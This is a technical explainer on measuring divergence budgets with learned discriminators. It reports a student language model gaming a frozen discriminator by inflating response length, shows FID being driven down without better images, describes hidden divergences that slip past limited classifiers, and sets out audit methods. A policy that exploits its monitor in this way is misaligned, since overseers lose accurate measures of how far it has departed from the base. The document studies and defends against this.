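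In the frozen version, the student was first fine-tuned on the teacher's responses for one pass through the data. The discriminator then trained for two passes on outputs from this fixed student. After that, the discriminator was frozen and the student trained against it. After around 300 training steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator. The student's responses grew to as many as 1,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while the teacher averaged 329 on test prompts from the same dataset. When the discriminator was trained alongside the student instead, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

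This experiment uses the discriminator's score as the reward, not as a budget. The student has no limit ε to satisfy and no other objective pulling it away from the teacher. The result is still relevant to budgets because rewarding high scores amounts to penalizing the plug-in KL. Let Q be the teacher's distribution and P the student's. With unlimited data, the loss on pairs leads to a score of ln(Q/P), which is −d, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels because the training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt. The student was therefore in the position of a policy trained only to satisfy a KL penalty, and the frozen discriminator let it do so by moving away from the teacher.

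The figure of 300 steps doesn't carry over to optimization under a divergence budget. There, the pressure to lower the estimate eases once it is below ε, which could delay the failure. An objective that rewards unusual outputs could cause the failure sooner.

Length was plausibly the weak point because it was nearly useless for telling the students' responses from the teacher's, much like x₂ in the Gaussian example. Students that Chi and colleagues had fine-tuned on the teacher's responses wrote 318 to 329 tokens on average, almost exactly the teacher's length, so training would have done little to make the discriminator give long responses a low score. Chi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

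*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in models that grade answers to mathematics problems. When the grading model stays fixed, the language model can find output patterns that score well whether or not the answer is correct, and training may fail badly in its later stages.

### Fréchet Inception Distance, a fixed measure under pressure

Researchers in image generation have much longer experience with a fixed learned measure. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the categories of a dataset called ImageNet. The network computes 2,048 features for each image. FID takes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these features over each set of images and combines them:

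FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

The subscripts stand for real and generated images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means a closer match. FID resembles a frozen discriminator in that the network stays the same while the generator changes, although FID isn't a density ratio or a classifier's output.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, lowered FID without changing the generator. They generated 250,000 images, gave each a sampling weight, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimize FID. Then they sampled 50,000 images according to those weights. Across five datasets, FID fell by 42% to 72%; for photographs of faces, it fell from 5.30 to 1.78. They note that a 60% improvement would normally count as a major breakthrough and should be clearly visible, but the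 images did not look clearly better. Visible flaws were about as common in the images with the largest weights as in those with the smallest.

They also computed the same distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and the resampled images improved by only 4% to 11%. A small part of the gain may therefore be real, but most of it depends on the Inception features. ImageNet has no category for a person or a face, so on photographs of faces those features respond to things like seat belts and bow ties. Choosing images that contain these objects in the right proportions lowers FID without improving the faces.

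In a more extreme case, Chen (2026, *What FID Hides*) started from 512 images of random noise and optimized the pixels until the mean and covariance of the Inception features matched those of real photographs. The results still look like noise, but their FID was 24.7, lower than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs from outside the reference set. (Both numbers are high because FID is biased upwards in small samples.) Chen also gives the general reason, which is that any distribution of features that isn't concentrated on a single point shares its mean and covariance with some different distribution, so the FID between the two is exactly zero.

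Until recently, few people used FID as a training objective, because a reliable estimate needs around 50,000 images and computing gradients through all of them at every step takes too much computation. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, avoided this by keeping running averages of the feature statistics and computing gradients only for the current batch of 1,024 images. Their best generators reached an FID of 0.72. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68 against the training set, so by this measure the generated images are closer to the training photographs than the validation photographs are. In side-by-side comparisons, people still preferred real images, even to those from the strongest generator in the study.

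Some of the improvement was real, though. Yang and colleagues judged that a generator optimized on Inception features alone looked better than the one they started from. In a study with 17 participants and 2,929 votes, people also preferred generators optimized on three networks' features at once to the originals. Optimizing a fixed measure can help for a while if the measure captures flaws in the starting point.

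The gain reversed when Yang and colleagues, as a stress test, optimized FID and a related Inception-based score with a learning rate 100 times their usual one. FID still improved, from 3.31 to 2.09, but the images had unnatural colours and obvious artifacts. The distance averaged over six different networks, scaled so that real validation images score 1, worsened from 13.7 to 50.7.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions at an ordinary learning rate. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *AdvFD* that between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception distance of a generator trained on Inception features fell by 29.4% while its CLIP distance rose by 8.5%. They attribute this to the features being fixed rather than to the Inception network itself. In their experiments, adding another copy of that network made results worse when the copy was frozen and better when it kept training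 alongside the generator.

FID ought to be harder to game than a KL estimate from a single frozen discriminator. The KL estimate is the average of one function, whereas FID compares 2,048 means and about 2.1 million variances and covariances, recomputing them for the generator's current output.

### How this differs from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Gaming a frozen discriminator relies on the same kind of error. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call their resampling a form of adversarial attack, though a much weaker one than altering the images or the generator.

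An adversarial attacker needs only one input to be misclassified, but usually has to keep the change small enough to escape notice. A policy under a budget has to lower an average over all its outputs. It doesn't need to disguise them, because only the discriminator limits how far they can be from the base. In the Gaussian example, the outputs at (0, 4) are ordinary draws from a Gaussian that has shifted as a whole in a direction that d ignores.

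Gao and colleagues kept a generator fixed and optimized a single noise pattern to add to all of its images, with the sole aim of lowering FID. The score fell from 3.31 to 2.56, and the noise was plainly visible in the images.

Individual adversarial outputs can also matter under a budget, because the measured KL is an average of a quantity with no lower limit. Suppose the discriminator correctly assigns d = 5 to 90% of a policy's samples, and wrongly assigns d = −40 to a single output that makes up the other 10%. The measured KL is then 0.9 · 5 − 0.1 · 40 = 0.5 nats, while the true KL is more than 4 nats.

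None of this requires access to the discriminator's gradients. Gao et al. and Yang et al. computed gradients through the feature network, but the student in Chi et al. learned only from the scores of responses it had sampled.

### When freezing is defensible

Freezing is reasonable when the policy will stay close to the one that supplied the discriminator's training samples. For a perfect discriminator, the shortfall is exactly KL(P‖P₀), the divergence of the current policy from the early one. In the Gaussian example, this is half the squared distance the mean has moved since freezing, which gives 0.02 nats for a move of 0.2, 0.5 nats for a move of 1, and 8.5 nats for the move to (0, 4). With a budget of 1 nat, the first error is negligible and the second is half the budget.

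If a model assigns probabilities to its outputs, an engineer can save a copy of the early policy, P₀, and compute KL(P‖P₀) directly, even if the base exists only as samples. Once this divergence is no longer small compared with ε, the frozen discriminator's estimate is out of date. A small divergence limits only the error due to drift, since the discriminator may already have been wrong about the early policy. The number of training steps is a poorer guide to drift, because how far the policy moves in each step depends on the learning rate and the strength of the objective. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this problem by continuing to update their discriminator as the policy trains.

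How directly the measure is optimized also matters. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider FID highly dependable for tracking a training run, and they find that improvements from routine hyperparameter tuning usually correspond to better images. They are much more cautious about using it to compare very different architectures or training methods. Similarly, a frozen discriminator may be good enough to rank a few candidate policies that were trained without it, but still fail as a penalty.

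A frozen discriminator's failure is often visible in the training logs. If the budget is limiting the policy, the reading should stay near ε and λ should stay above zero. When λ falls to zero and the objective keeps climbing, either the policy has found improvements that stay close to the base or the discriminator no longer detects its departures from the base. A reading lower than the average of d over fresh base samples is stronger evidence of failure. In the Gaussian example that average is −0.5, so the reading of −3.5 shows that the policy differs from the base, even though it satisfies the constraint. A logistic loss above 1.386 on fresh samples means the discriminator now does worse than guessing and no longer describes the current policy.

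At (0, 4) the reading is −0.5, the same as for the base, so comparing it with the reading for base samples would reveal nothing. The engineer then has to check the outputs without using the discriminator. For images, that could mean measuring distance in another network's features. In Chi and colleagues' frozen run, a plot of response length would have been enough, since the longest responses were about four times the teacher's average.

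## What it proves when a well-trained discriminator finds no difference

A discriminator can miss a divergence because it is undertrained or because the policy has moved since its last update. Suppose an engineer has fixed both problems, so the discriminator is the best its architecture allows for the current policy, with as many samples as it needs, but it still does no better than guessing, with a loss of 1.386. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the same situation in GANs: the distributions really are close, or the class of discriminators is too weak to detect the difference.

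P and Q are close if the true divergence between them is small. They are indistinguishable to a class of discriminators if no member of the class can tell their samples apart. A divergence budget requires P and Q to be close, but a discriminator tests only whether they are indistinguishable.

### Four bits of divergence that three-bit tests miss

An example with short strings shows how far apart the two can be. Each output is a string of 8 bits, and the base produces all 256 strings equally often. The optimized policy picks four random bits a, b, c and d, then appends four check bits:

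a + b + c, a + b + d, a + c + d, b + c + d

Each check bit is 0 if its sum is even and 1 if it is odd. The 16 possible outputs are the codewords of the extended Hamming [8,4] code. Each codeword has probability 1/16 under P and 1/256 under Q, so the ratio P/Q is 16 for every output of P. The true KL is ln 16, about 2.77 nats (4 bits), and the true chi-squared is 15.

At any three of the eight positions, each of the eight possible patterns appears in exactly two codewords under P, so all patterns are equally likely, as they are under Q. Codewords are the strings that satisfy 15 parity rules, such as "the first, second, third and fifth bits have an even sum". Fourteen of these rules involve four bits and one involves all eight, so three bits are too few to check any rule. *On closeness to k-wise uniformity* (2018) gives the general version. A distribution is k-wise uniform if any k of its bits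 are jointly uniform, and a linear code has this property when its shortest parity rule involves k + 1 bits.

Take a discriminator whose output d is a sum of terms that each depend on at most three bits. Logistic regression on the bits and on all products of two or three of them is of this kind. Every term has the same average under P and Q, so d does too. Call that average c. Because ln(1 + e^d) and ln(1 + e^(−d)) are convex in d, their averages can't be below their values at c:

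L(d) ≥ ln(1 + e^(−c)) + ln(1 + e^c) ≥ 2 ln 2

No discriminator of this kind can beat guessing. The KL bounds fail in the same way, since

E_P[T] − ln E_Q[e^T] ≤ E_P[T] − E_Q[T] = 0

The rescaled chi-squared bound has the difference of the two averages in its numerator, so it is zero as well.

A slightly different discriminator gets a very different result:

| What the discriminator can use | Best lower bound on KL, bits |
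| --- | --- |
| Sums of functions of up to 3 bits | 0 |
| Only the number of ones in the string | 1.97 |
| Sums of functions of up to 4 bits | 4 |

Counting ones helps because every codeword contains 0, 4 or 8 ones, but only 28% of base strings do. With functions of four bits, the discriminator can count how many of the 14 four-bit rules a string satisfies. A codeword satisfies all 14 and any other string at most 7, so the best bound rises from zero with functions of three bits to the full 4 bits with functions of four. This increase can't be predicted from the three-bit result.

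Longer strings can hide a larger divergence. The [8,4] code belongs to the first-order Reed–Muller family, whose 64-bit code has 128 codewords. Any three of its bits are still exactly uniform, but a policy that writes only its codewords has a true KL of 57 bits.

### An objective that pays for the hidden pattern

Suppose the objective assigns a reward of 1 to a codeword and 0 to any other string. The table shows the reward a policy can get and what the best three-bit discriminator measures.

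| Policy | Average reward | Measured KL, nats | True KL, nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Half base strings, half random codewords | 0.53 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Random codewords only | 1 | 0 | 2.77 |
| Always the string of eight zeros | 1 | 5.55 | 5.55 |

A budget of 1 nat on the true divergence would limit the policy to writing codewords at most 59% of the time, but the same budget on the measured divergence lets it write them every time. The policy can also get there gradually, by replacing more and more base strings with random codewords, and the measured divergence stays at zero throughout. Raising the penalty weight λ makes no difference, because the policy that writes random codewords gets the highest possible reward and incurs no penalty at any weight.

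The penalty does prevent the policy from always writing the same codeword. Such a policy has an even larger true divergence, and the discriminator detects it easily. The penalty therefore keeps the policy spread evenly over the codewords, which removes only half of the 8 bits of divergence.

The error also invalidates Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee from the first section. Measured in standard deviations under the base, the reward in this example rises by √15, or 3.87. With a correlation of 0.8 and the true chi-squared of 15, the formula gives a guaranteed gain of 1.94 in true reward. With the measured chi-squared of zero, it gives 4.84, which is impossible because the change in any reward's average, in these units, can't exceed the square root of the true chi-squared.

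The same fact offers a partial check. The reward is a function of the output, so an engineer can use it as h in the rescaled chi-squared bound, which here gives 3.87² = 15, the entire true divergence. More generally, an optimizer can benefit from a hidden difference only if the objective responds to it and the discriminator doesn't. But this check detects only the divergence needed to produce the gain in reward. For the policy that always writes eight zeros, it would detect only 2.77 of the 5.55 nats.

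### How much a network of a given size can miss

Real discriminators are neural networks, which can combine many inputs at once but have a limited number of parameters. Suppose a policy draws m outputs from the base once and then only repeats them. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves that if m is roughly p/ε², up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, then with high probability no network with p parameters can tell the policy from the base. Here ε is the largest difference in the network's average output, on a scale from 0 to 1, that still counts as no difference.

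For a single network, the average output over m random base samples is within ε of the average over the whole base, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in mε². Networks with nearly the same parameters give nearly the same outputs, so a finite list of networks can approximate all of them, and the length of this list grows exponentially in p. Once mε² is somewhat larger than p, each network's chance of an error larger than ε is so small that the chance of any network on the list having such an error is also small.

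For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.01, p/ε² is 10 billion. If the base spreads its probability evenly over 2^200 possible outputs, a policy confined to 10 billion of them has a true KL of about 167 bits. This estimate omits the constant and the logarithmic factor, so it only indicates the scale. Doubling the discriminator's size doubles the number of outputs the policy needs to go undetected, which lowers the hidden KL by 1 bit. For a continuous base, the KL is infinite, and Arora and colleagues show that even JS is at its maximum of ln 2.

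More samples don't help the discriminator, because its size limits what it can detect. Training also doesn't have to move a GAN out of this state. Arora and colleagues prove that if a generator network can place its output at any chosen point, the discriminator can do no better than guess against a mixture of roughly p/ε² such generators. A single, larger network can imitate the whole mixture.

For a divergence budget, this policy is less worrying than its KL suggests. It repeats ordinary base outputs, so its average reward is almost the same as the base's, and the objective doesn't push the optimizer toward it. Its outputs are less varied than the base's, which an audit may detect by looking for repeats.

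### Generators that fool every efficient discriminator

*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, a discriminator much larger than the policy can still miss differences that matter.

The assumption concerns pseudorandom generators, which are functions that stretch a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. A test is efficient if its size grows at most polynomially with the length of the seed. Chen and colleagues assume that some pseudorandom generators are local, meaning that each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, however long the seed is. Nobody has proved this, but cryptographers widely believe it, and several large families of algorithms provably fail to break the leading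 candidate, which Oded Goldreich proposed.

An ordinary pseudorandom generator wouldn't do. Written as a neural network, it could react so sharply to tiny changes in its input that the generator would belong to a more powerful class than its discriminators. With a local one, a network of constant size can compute each output bit, so the generator is simpler than the discriminators it fools. The construction has four steps:

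1. Stretch m random bits into a longer string with the local generator.
2. Split the string into groups and read each group as a binary fraction, which gives numbers that look uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
3. Feed these numbers into a network that would produce exactly the target distribution if they really were uniform.
4. Replace the random bits at the start with Gaussian noise, passing each value through a steep ramp that turns nearly all of them into −1 or 1.

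If an efficient discriminator could tell the results from the target, running the later steps and then the discriminator would be an efficient test that breaks the local generator, which contradicts the assumption. Yet the output is far from the target, because a generator with m random bits as input has at most 2^m possible outputs, and the theorem applies to targets too varied for 2^m points to approximate.

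Chen and colleagues measure "far" by Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They chose it because it's less strict than KL, which is infinite whenever the generator produces something the target never does. Under their theorem, the Wasserstein distance stays above a fixed constant as the seed gets longer, while the difference any polynomial-size discriminator can find becomes negligible or as small as the designer chooses.

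They also tested Goldreich's candidate with a 50-bit seed and a 200-bit output. Each output bit combines five seed bits, adding three of them to the product of the other two and keeping only whether the result is odd or even. The target was uniform over all 200-bit strings. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units each, and all four had a higher test loss than guessing.

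The true KL here is at least 150 bits, since a 50-bit seed can't supply more than 50 bits of randomness. At least 98% of random 200-bit strings also differ from every possible output of the generator in more than 40 positions. The experiment is modest evidence, because four fairly small networks trained in one way may have missed a pattern that another network would find. Someone who knew the construction could also, in principle, try all 2^50 seeds. The theorem's stronger claim depends on the assumption and concerns long seeds.

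### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem proves that such generators exist. Chen and colleagues concede that ordinary GAN training is quite unlikely to produce one, and they suggest that training may steer generators away from these solutions. GAN training doesn't reward a generator for concentrating on a hidden pattern, but optimization under a divergence budget favors doing so if the objective rewards the pattern.

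An incentive is not enough if the policy never receives the reward. In the 8-bit example, one base string in 16 is a codeword, so a policy that learns by trial and error gets many rewarded examples. With the 64-bit code, the base writes a codeword about once in 10^17 outputs, so the policy would almost certainly never produce one.

Partial credit makes a large hidden divergence much easier to reach. Suppose the objective divides a 64-bit string into eight blocks and rewards each block that is a codeword of the 8-bit code. The policy can learn the blocks one at a time, with frequent rewards for each. Once it has learned them all, its true KL is 32 bits and its true chi-squared is above 4 billion, but any three bits are still exactly uniform, so the three-bit discriminator estimates zero divergence. A policy that makes many small, individually rewarded changes is a more plausible concern than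 one that happens to find a cryptographic generator.

A learned reward model also can't give a policy an incentive to become one of Chen and colleagues' cryptographic generators. Any objective that a polynomial-size network can compute from the output, without extreme sensitivity to its input, is itself one of the discriminators that can't distinguish these generators from the target distribution. Its average value would therefore be almost the same for both. An objective that did create this incentive would have to be infeasible to compute from the outputs or depend on something else, such as the seed.

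Real discriminators are far less capable than the set of all polynomial-size networks. In practice, the risk is that the objective depends on patterns the discriminator can't represent. This could happen when a large reward model or a long simulation computes the objective while a small network measures the divergence. The gap in capability between the two depends on the system, and neither theorem provides an estimate of it.

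### What a finite sample can rule out

So far we have assumed unlimited samples. McAllester and Stratos proved that a guaranteed lower bound on KL from N base samples can't exceed about ln N, even if the discriminator has unlimited capacity. For 40,000 samples, this limit is 10.6 nats, or 15.3 bits.

The limit applies even to someone who knows P's density exactly and needs samples only from Q. N samples often can't distinguish Q from a second base, Q′, that draws from Q with probability 1 − 1/N and from P with probability 1/N. The density of Q′ is at least P/N everywhere, so KL(P‖Q′) is at most ln N. About 37% of the time, N samples from Q′ include no draws from P and so look exactly like samples from Q. A procedure that often reported a lower bound above ln N for Q would therefore do so too often for Q′, where the bound would be false. At 99% confidence, the reported bound must stay below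 ln N for at least 96% of samples from Q.

*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for the more common case in which both distributions are known only through n samples from each. Belghazi and colleagues had claimed that their estimator needs far fewer samples, but McAllester and Stratos found that the proof misapplies a standard inequality and that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially.

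With 40,000 base samples, a budget of 1 nat is well below the limit, so a guaranteed bound may still prove a violation. With a budget of 20 nats, no such bound could reliably prove one, however far the policy had moved, because ln N reaches 20 only at about 485 million base samples. Stronger assumptions about the distributions may allow larger bounds. McAllester and Stratos also propose an estimator based on the difference between two entropies, which can give large values but is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

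Samples alone still can't supply a finite upper bound, even when P and Q are identical and the true divergence is zero. Suppose we change P slightly, so that one time in 100N it produces something Q never does. The KL and chi-squared divergences become infinite, but N samples from P will miss the change about 99% of the time. The change can be made arbitrarily rare, so that the samples almost always look the same with or without it. A procedure whose upper bound holds with 99% confidence for all distributions must therefore return infinity at least 99% of the time, even when P and Q are identical.

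The rare behaviour needn't be impossible under the base to matter. Suppose some region of outputs has a probability of 0.00001 under P and 10^−12 under Q. The expected number of hits in 40,000 samples from P is 0.4, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.4) = 0.67. Its contributions to the two divergences are:

KL: 0.00001 · ln(10^7) = 0.00016 nats

χ²: (0.00001)² / 10^−12 = 100

This region is negligible for a KL budget but matters for Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee. At a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 100, the proxy has to rise by more than 6 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement. About 300,000 samples from P would give a 95% chance of at least one landing in the region.

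Whether the KL or the chi-squared figure is the better guide depends on how bad the outputs in that region are. In a system that produces a million outputs a day, the base would produce one of them about every 2,700 years and the optimized policy about ten a day. That might be harmless if they are oddly worded sentences, but not if they recommend fatal drug doses. If the objective strongly rewarded such outputs, optimization would usually make them more common until they appeared in samples, so a region that stays this rare is more likely to be a side effect.

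### When an undetected difference is harmless

A divergence budget is meant to protect the true reward, so one can reply that a difference that doesn't affect the true reward doesn't matter, however large its KL. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar for GANs. They argue that if no efficient algorithm can tell a generator's outputs from the target, the outputs should be good enough for people and for every later use, since those uses presumably rely on efficient computation too.

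The reply has a precise form for budgets. Suppose the true reward R is one of the functions that the discriminator class can represent. Then the rescaled chi-squared bound applies with h = R, and the best reading that any member of the class could give limits how much R can change:

(E_P[R] − E_Q[R])² / Var_Q(R) ≤ best measured χ²

If the best reading is 0.25, the average true reward has changed by at most half a standard deviation, whatever the true chi-squared is. In the code example, a true reward made up of three-bit functions would have exactly the same average under P as under the base. A reading of zero would then show that the policy had done no harm but had also achieved no improvement.

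To use this argument, an engineer has to know that the true reward lies within the class, but usually nobody has written it down. If codewords are harmful in the example, the share of the policy's outputs that cause harm rises from 6% to 100%, while the three-bit discriminator still estimates zero divergence.

An engineer may know which variables the true reward depends on without knowing the formula, and giving the discriminator all of them can help. But the network may still be unable to represent the right function of those variables. The three-bit discriminator in the code example has this limitation even though it has access to all eight bits.

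The engineer also has to know that the trained discriminator is close to the best in its class. Chen and colleagues' broader version of the reply has a much stronger requirement, that every efficient test would fail. Training one network can't establish that, and it is probably too hard to prove mathematically. They show that proving it for certain explicit generators, even against quite small networks of fixed depth, would settle a major open problem in the theory of computation.

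Rare and severe harms remain a problem even when the true reward is in the class. The inequality measures change in standard deviations under the base, and a harm with a base probability of 10^−12 could account for nearly all of that standard deviation without ever appearing in the data. An engineer who estimates the standard deviation from 40,000 base samples would then greatly underestimate it, and would calculate a limit on lost reward that is far too low.

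## Checking a finished run for hidden divergence

After optimization ends, the policy can no longer change to exploit a discriminator's errors, so an engineer can measure the divergence again with an audit discriminator, a new classifier that played no part in the run. *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017) describes this arrangement for image generators, using an "independent critic" that evaluates the generator but never passes it gradients. If the audit discriminator separates the policy's outputs from the base's well enough, the policy has exceeded its divergence budget. Failure to separate them doesn't show that the policy stayed within budget, because samples alone can't give an upper bound on the divergence.

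### Running the audit

1. Freeze the policy, along with any settings that affect its outputs, such as sampling temperature.
2. Draw fresh samples from the policy and from the base under the same conditions.
3. Split the samples into training, validation and test parts, keeping each trajectory whole.
4. Train several audit discriminators from scratch, with different architectures, inputs and sizes.
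5. Use the validation part to choose a discriminator, evaluate it once on the test part, and report the result with a confidence interval.

Fresh base samples matter because a policy can end up closer to the samples it trained against than to the base itself. In the Real NVP experiments, the measured distance from the generated images to the training images was much smaller than to the validation images. But *Quantitatively Evaluating GANs With Divergences Proposed for Training* (2018) found no sign of this on a dataset of clothing images. If the base exists only as a fixed dataset, the engineer has to set part of it aside before optimization starts.

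The sampling conditions have to match because a classifier will use any difference between the two sets of samples. If one set has numbers rounded to fewer digits, the audit can wrongly indicate that the policy exceeded its divergence budget. Lopez-Paz and Oquab, whose test appears below, suggest inspecting the examples that the classifier labels most confidently, which is a good way to catch such artifacts.

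Splitting by step instead of by trajectory can also produce a false alarm. Suppose each simulated highway trip has its own random traffic density. A network can memorize which densities occurred in the optimized policy's trips and then correctly label other steps from those trips, even if the two policies are identical. Correlated steps also make confidence intervals too narrow, since 200 trips of 1,000 steps may carry little more information than 200 independent samples. One solution is to take a single step from each trip, choosing step t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t, which gives independent draws from the occupancy measure.

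The audit discriminators should start from new random weights, since copying the training discriminator's weights could also copy its errors. A similar architecture can share those errors even when the weights are new. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020) scored three kinds of image generator with a convolutional network, and the GAN beat the other two. The paper suggests that the GAN may have won simply because its training objective closely resembled the score. An engineer can also give the audit discriminators different inputs, such as features from another pretrained network, or whole trajectories instead of single steps. The objective's own score is a useful extra input, since it revealed the entire hidden divergence in the code example.

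Validation data shows when to stop training each discriminator. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), critics trained on only 1,000 images of handwritten digits overfitted. Their training and validation losses moved apart, and their distance estimates became unreliable.

Training and evaluating a discriminator on the same data is a form of what *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) calls double dipping. Picking the best of five discriminators by their test results is a milder form. An engineer can instead report all five with a 99% interval for each, which keeps the chance of any false refutation below about 5%.

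### From held-out accuracy to a bound

For the basic test, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) show in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* that if P and Q are identical, a classifier's accuracy on n held-out samples has mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 test samples, an accuracy above 52.6% rejects P = Q at the 5% level.

For a divergence budget this is the wrong hypothesis, because the optimized policy is supposed to differ from the base. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, point out that with enough data a good classifier will reject P = Q however small the difference is. They calculate a lower bound on the size of the difference instead. Total variation, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If a classifier correctly labels a share A_P of the optimized samples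 and a share A_Q of the base samples, then

TV(P, Q) ≥ A_P + A_Q − 1

Balanced accuracy is the average of A_P and A_Q, so a balanced accuracy of 75% implies a total variation of at least 0.5. Pinsker's inequality, KL ≥ 2 · TV², then gives a KL of at least 0.5 nats, which refutes any claim that the run stayed within 0.1 nats.

These shares come from a finite test set, so Michel and Näf subtract a margin. For 95% confidence it is

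1.645 · √( A_P(1 − A_P)/m + A_Q(1 − A_Q)/n )

where m and n are the numbers of optimized and base test samples. With 1,000 of each and both shares at 75%, total variation is at least 0.47 and KL at least 0.44 nats. With only 100 of each, KL is still at least 0.32 nats, well above 0.1.

Balanced accuracy is needed when the sample counts differ, because a classifier can get high overall accuracy by always choosing the larger class. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) reports that random forests tend to do this.

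Pinsker's inequality can never prove more than 2 nats, since total variation is at most 1. A better bound uses how often the classifier labels a sample as optimized, which is a share p of the time for samples from P and a share q for samples from Q:

KL(P‖Q) ≥ p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

The right-hand side is the KL after sorting all outputs into two groups, and grouping outputs can't increase KL. The same two shares, p and q, also give χ² ≥ (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)), which is the rescaled chi-squared bound with the label as h.

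| p | q | Balanced accuracy | KL from Pinsker | KL from p and q | χ² from p and q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 25% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1% | 74.5% | 0.48 | 1.61 | 24.3 |

The second row is the ramp example with a perfect classifier. Accuracy is slightly lower than in the first row, but the KL is three times as large. An engineer who reports only accuracy would miss the larger KL.

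When a classifier makes no mistakes, the margin formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is too optimistic, so an exact binomial interval is safer. If the classifier perfectly separates 100 optimized samples from 100 base samples, each true error rate could still be as high as 3.6%. With 95% confidence, the KL is therefore at least 3.0 nats.

The held-out loss gives another bound. As before, a loss of 1.20 implies JS ≥ ln 2 − 0.60 = 0.093. If the loss on individual samples has a standard deviation of 0.4, then with 1,000 test samples per side the bound at 95% confidence is 0.078. This is enough to show that the run exceeded a JS budget of 0.05, but the resulting bound on KL is weak. Since JS is at most TV · ln 2, a JS of 0.093 implies a total variation of at least 0.13 and, by Pinsker's inequality, a KL of at least 0.036 nats. To check a KL budget, it is better to evaluate the KL lower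 bounds directly on the test samples.

### Rare shifts and the choice of cutoff

A classifier normally labels a sample as optimized when the predicted probability of this is above 0.5. Michel and Näf show how this cutoff can hide a rare shift. They compared a 12-dimensional standard normal distribution with a copy in which 1% of samples had two coordinates shifted by 3, and trained a random forest on 10,000 samples of each. With the cutoff at 0.5, its labels were not significantly better than chance (p = 0.65). With the cutoff at 0.7, it flagged 75 of 10,000 samples from the shifted distribution and 13 from the original (p = 0.0009).

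The engineer has to choose the cutoff on validation data or use Michel and Näf's adaptive bound, which accounts for the search over cutoffs. Even the better cutoff captures little of the chi-squared divergence (χ²) here. The flag rates of 0.75% and 0.13% give a lower bound on χ² of about 0.03, before any margin for sampling error. The true value is 0.01² · (e^18 − 1), or about 6,600.

Counting labels also discards the classifier's confidence. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists the discreteness of accuracy as one reason accuracy-based tests lack power. The loss of power isn't always large, though. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (2016), Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman prove that when two Gaussians differ only in their means, a linear classifier's held-out accuracy detects the difference at the best possible rate.

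### Measuring what the audit would miss

An audit that finds no shift is informative only if it would probably have detected one large enough to matter. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for this probability, the power of the test. If the classifier's real accuracy is 52%, a test at the 5% level detects the shift about 35% of the time with 1,000 test samples and 99% of the time with 10,000. But using the formula requires the classifier's real accuracy, which nobody knows in advance.

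A more direct method is to test the audit on shifts of known size. The engineer takes a large pool of fresh base samples and selects those with some property more often than the rest. The selection weights, scaled to average 1, are the exact density ratio, so the engineer can easily calculate any divergence between the altered and original distributions. The engineer then runs the whole audit, including training, on the altered samples.

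The next table gives two simple shifts and one that involves several features. In the third, each sample starts with three independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time. Selecting for samples with an even number of features present doesn't change how often each feature, or each combination of two features, occurs. The final column gives the number of test samples per side that a perfect classifier needs for a 90% chance of showing that total variation is above zero.

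| Planted shift | True KL, nats | True χ² | Test samples per side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crawling rises from 1% to 10% | 0.14 | 0.82 | about 110 |
| A rarer behaviour rises from 0.01% to 1% | 0.04 | 0.98 | about 870 |
| An even number of features rises from 50% to 75% | 0.13 | 0.25 | about 60 |

These counts are minimums, because a real discriminator first has to learn which property matters. It might never learn the third shift, although that one needs the fewest test samples. For the rare shift, a pool of 40,000 base samples contains only about four examples of the behaviour. If the engineer reuses them, the discriminator can memorize them and make the audit look more sensitive than it is.

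Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025) automate the search for the smallest detectable shift in *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*. They first run their classifier-based test on many pairs of samples from the same reference distribution to find the threshold that the test statistic exceeds only 5% of the time by chance. Then they deform the reference and adjust the size of the deformation by bisection, repeating the test 100 times at each step. They report the size at which the average statistic just reaches the threshold, so a single test would miss a shift of that size roughly half the time. An engineer auditing a divergence budget may prefer the size that the audit detects 90% of the time.

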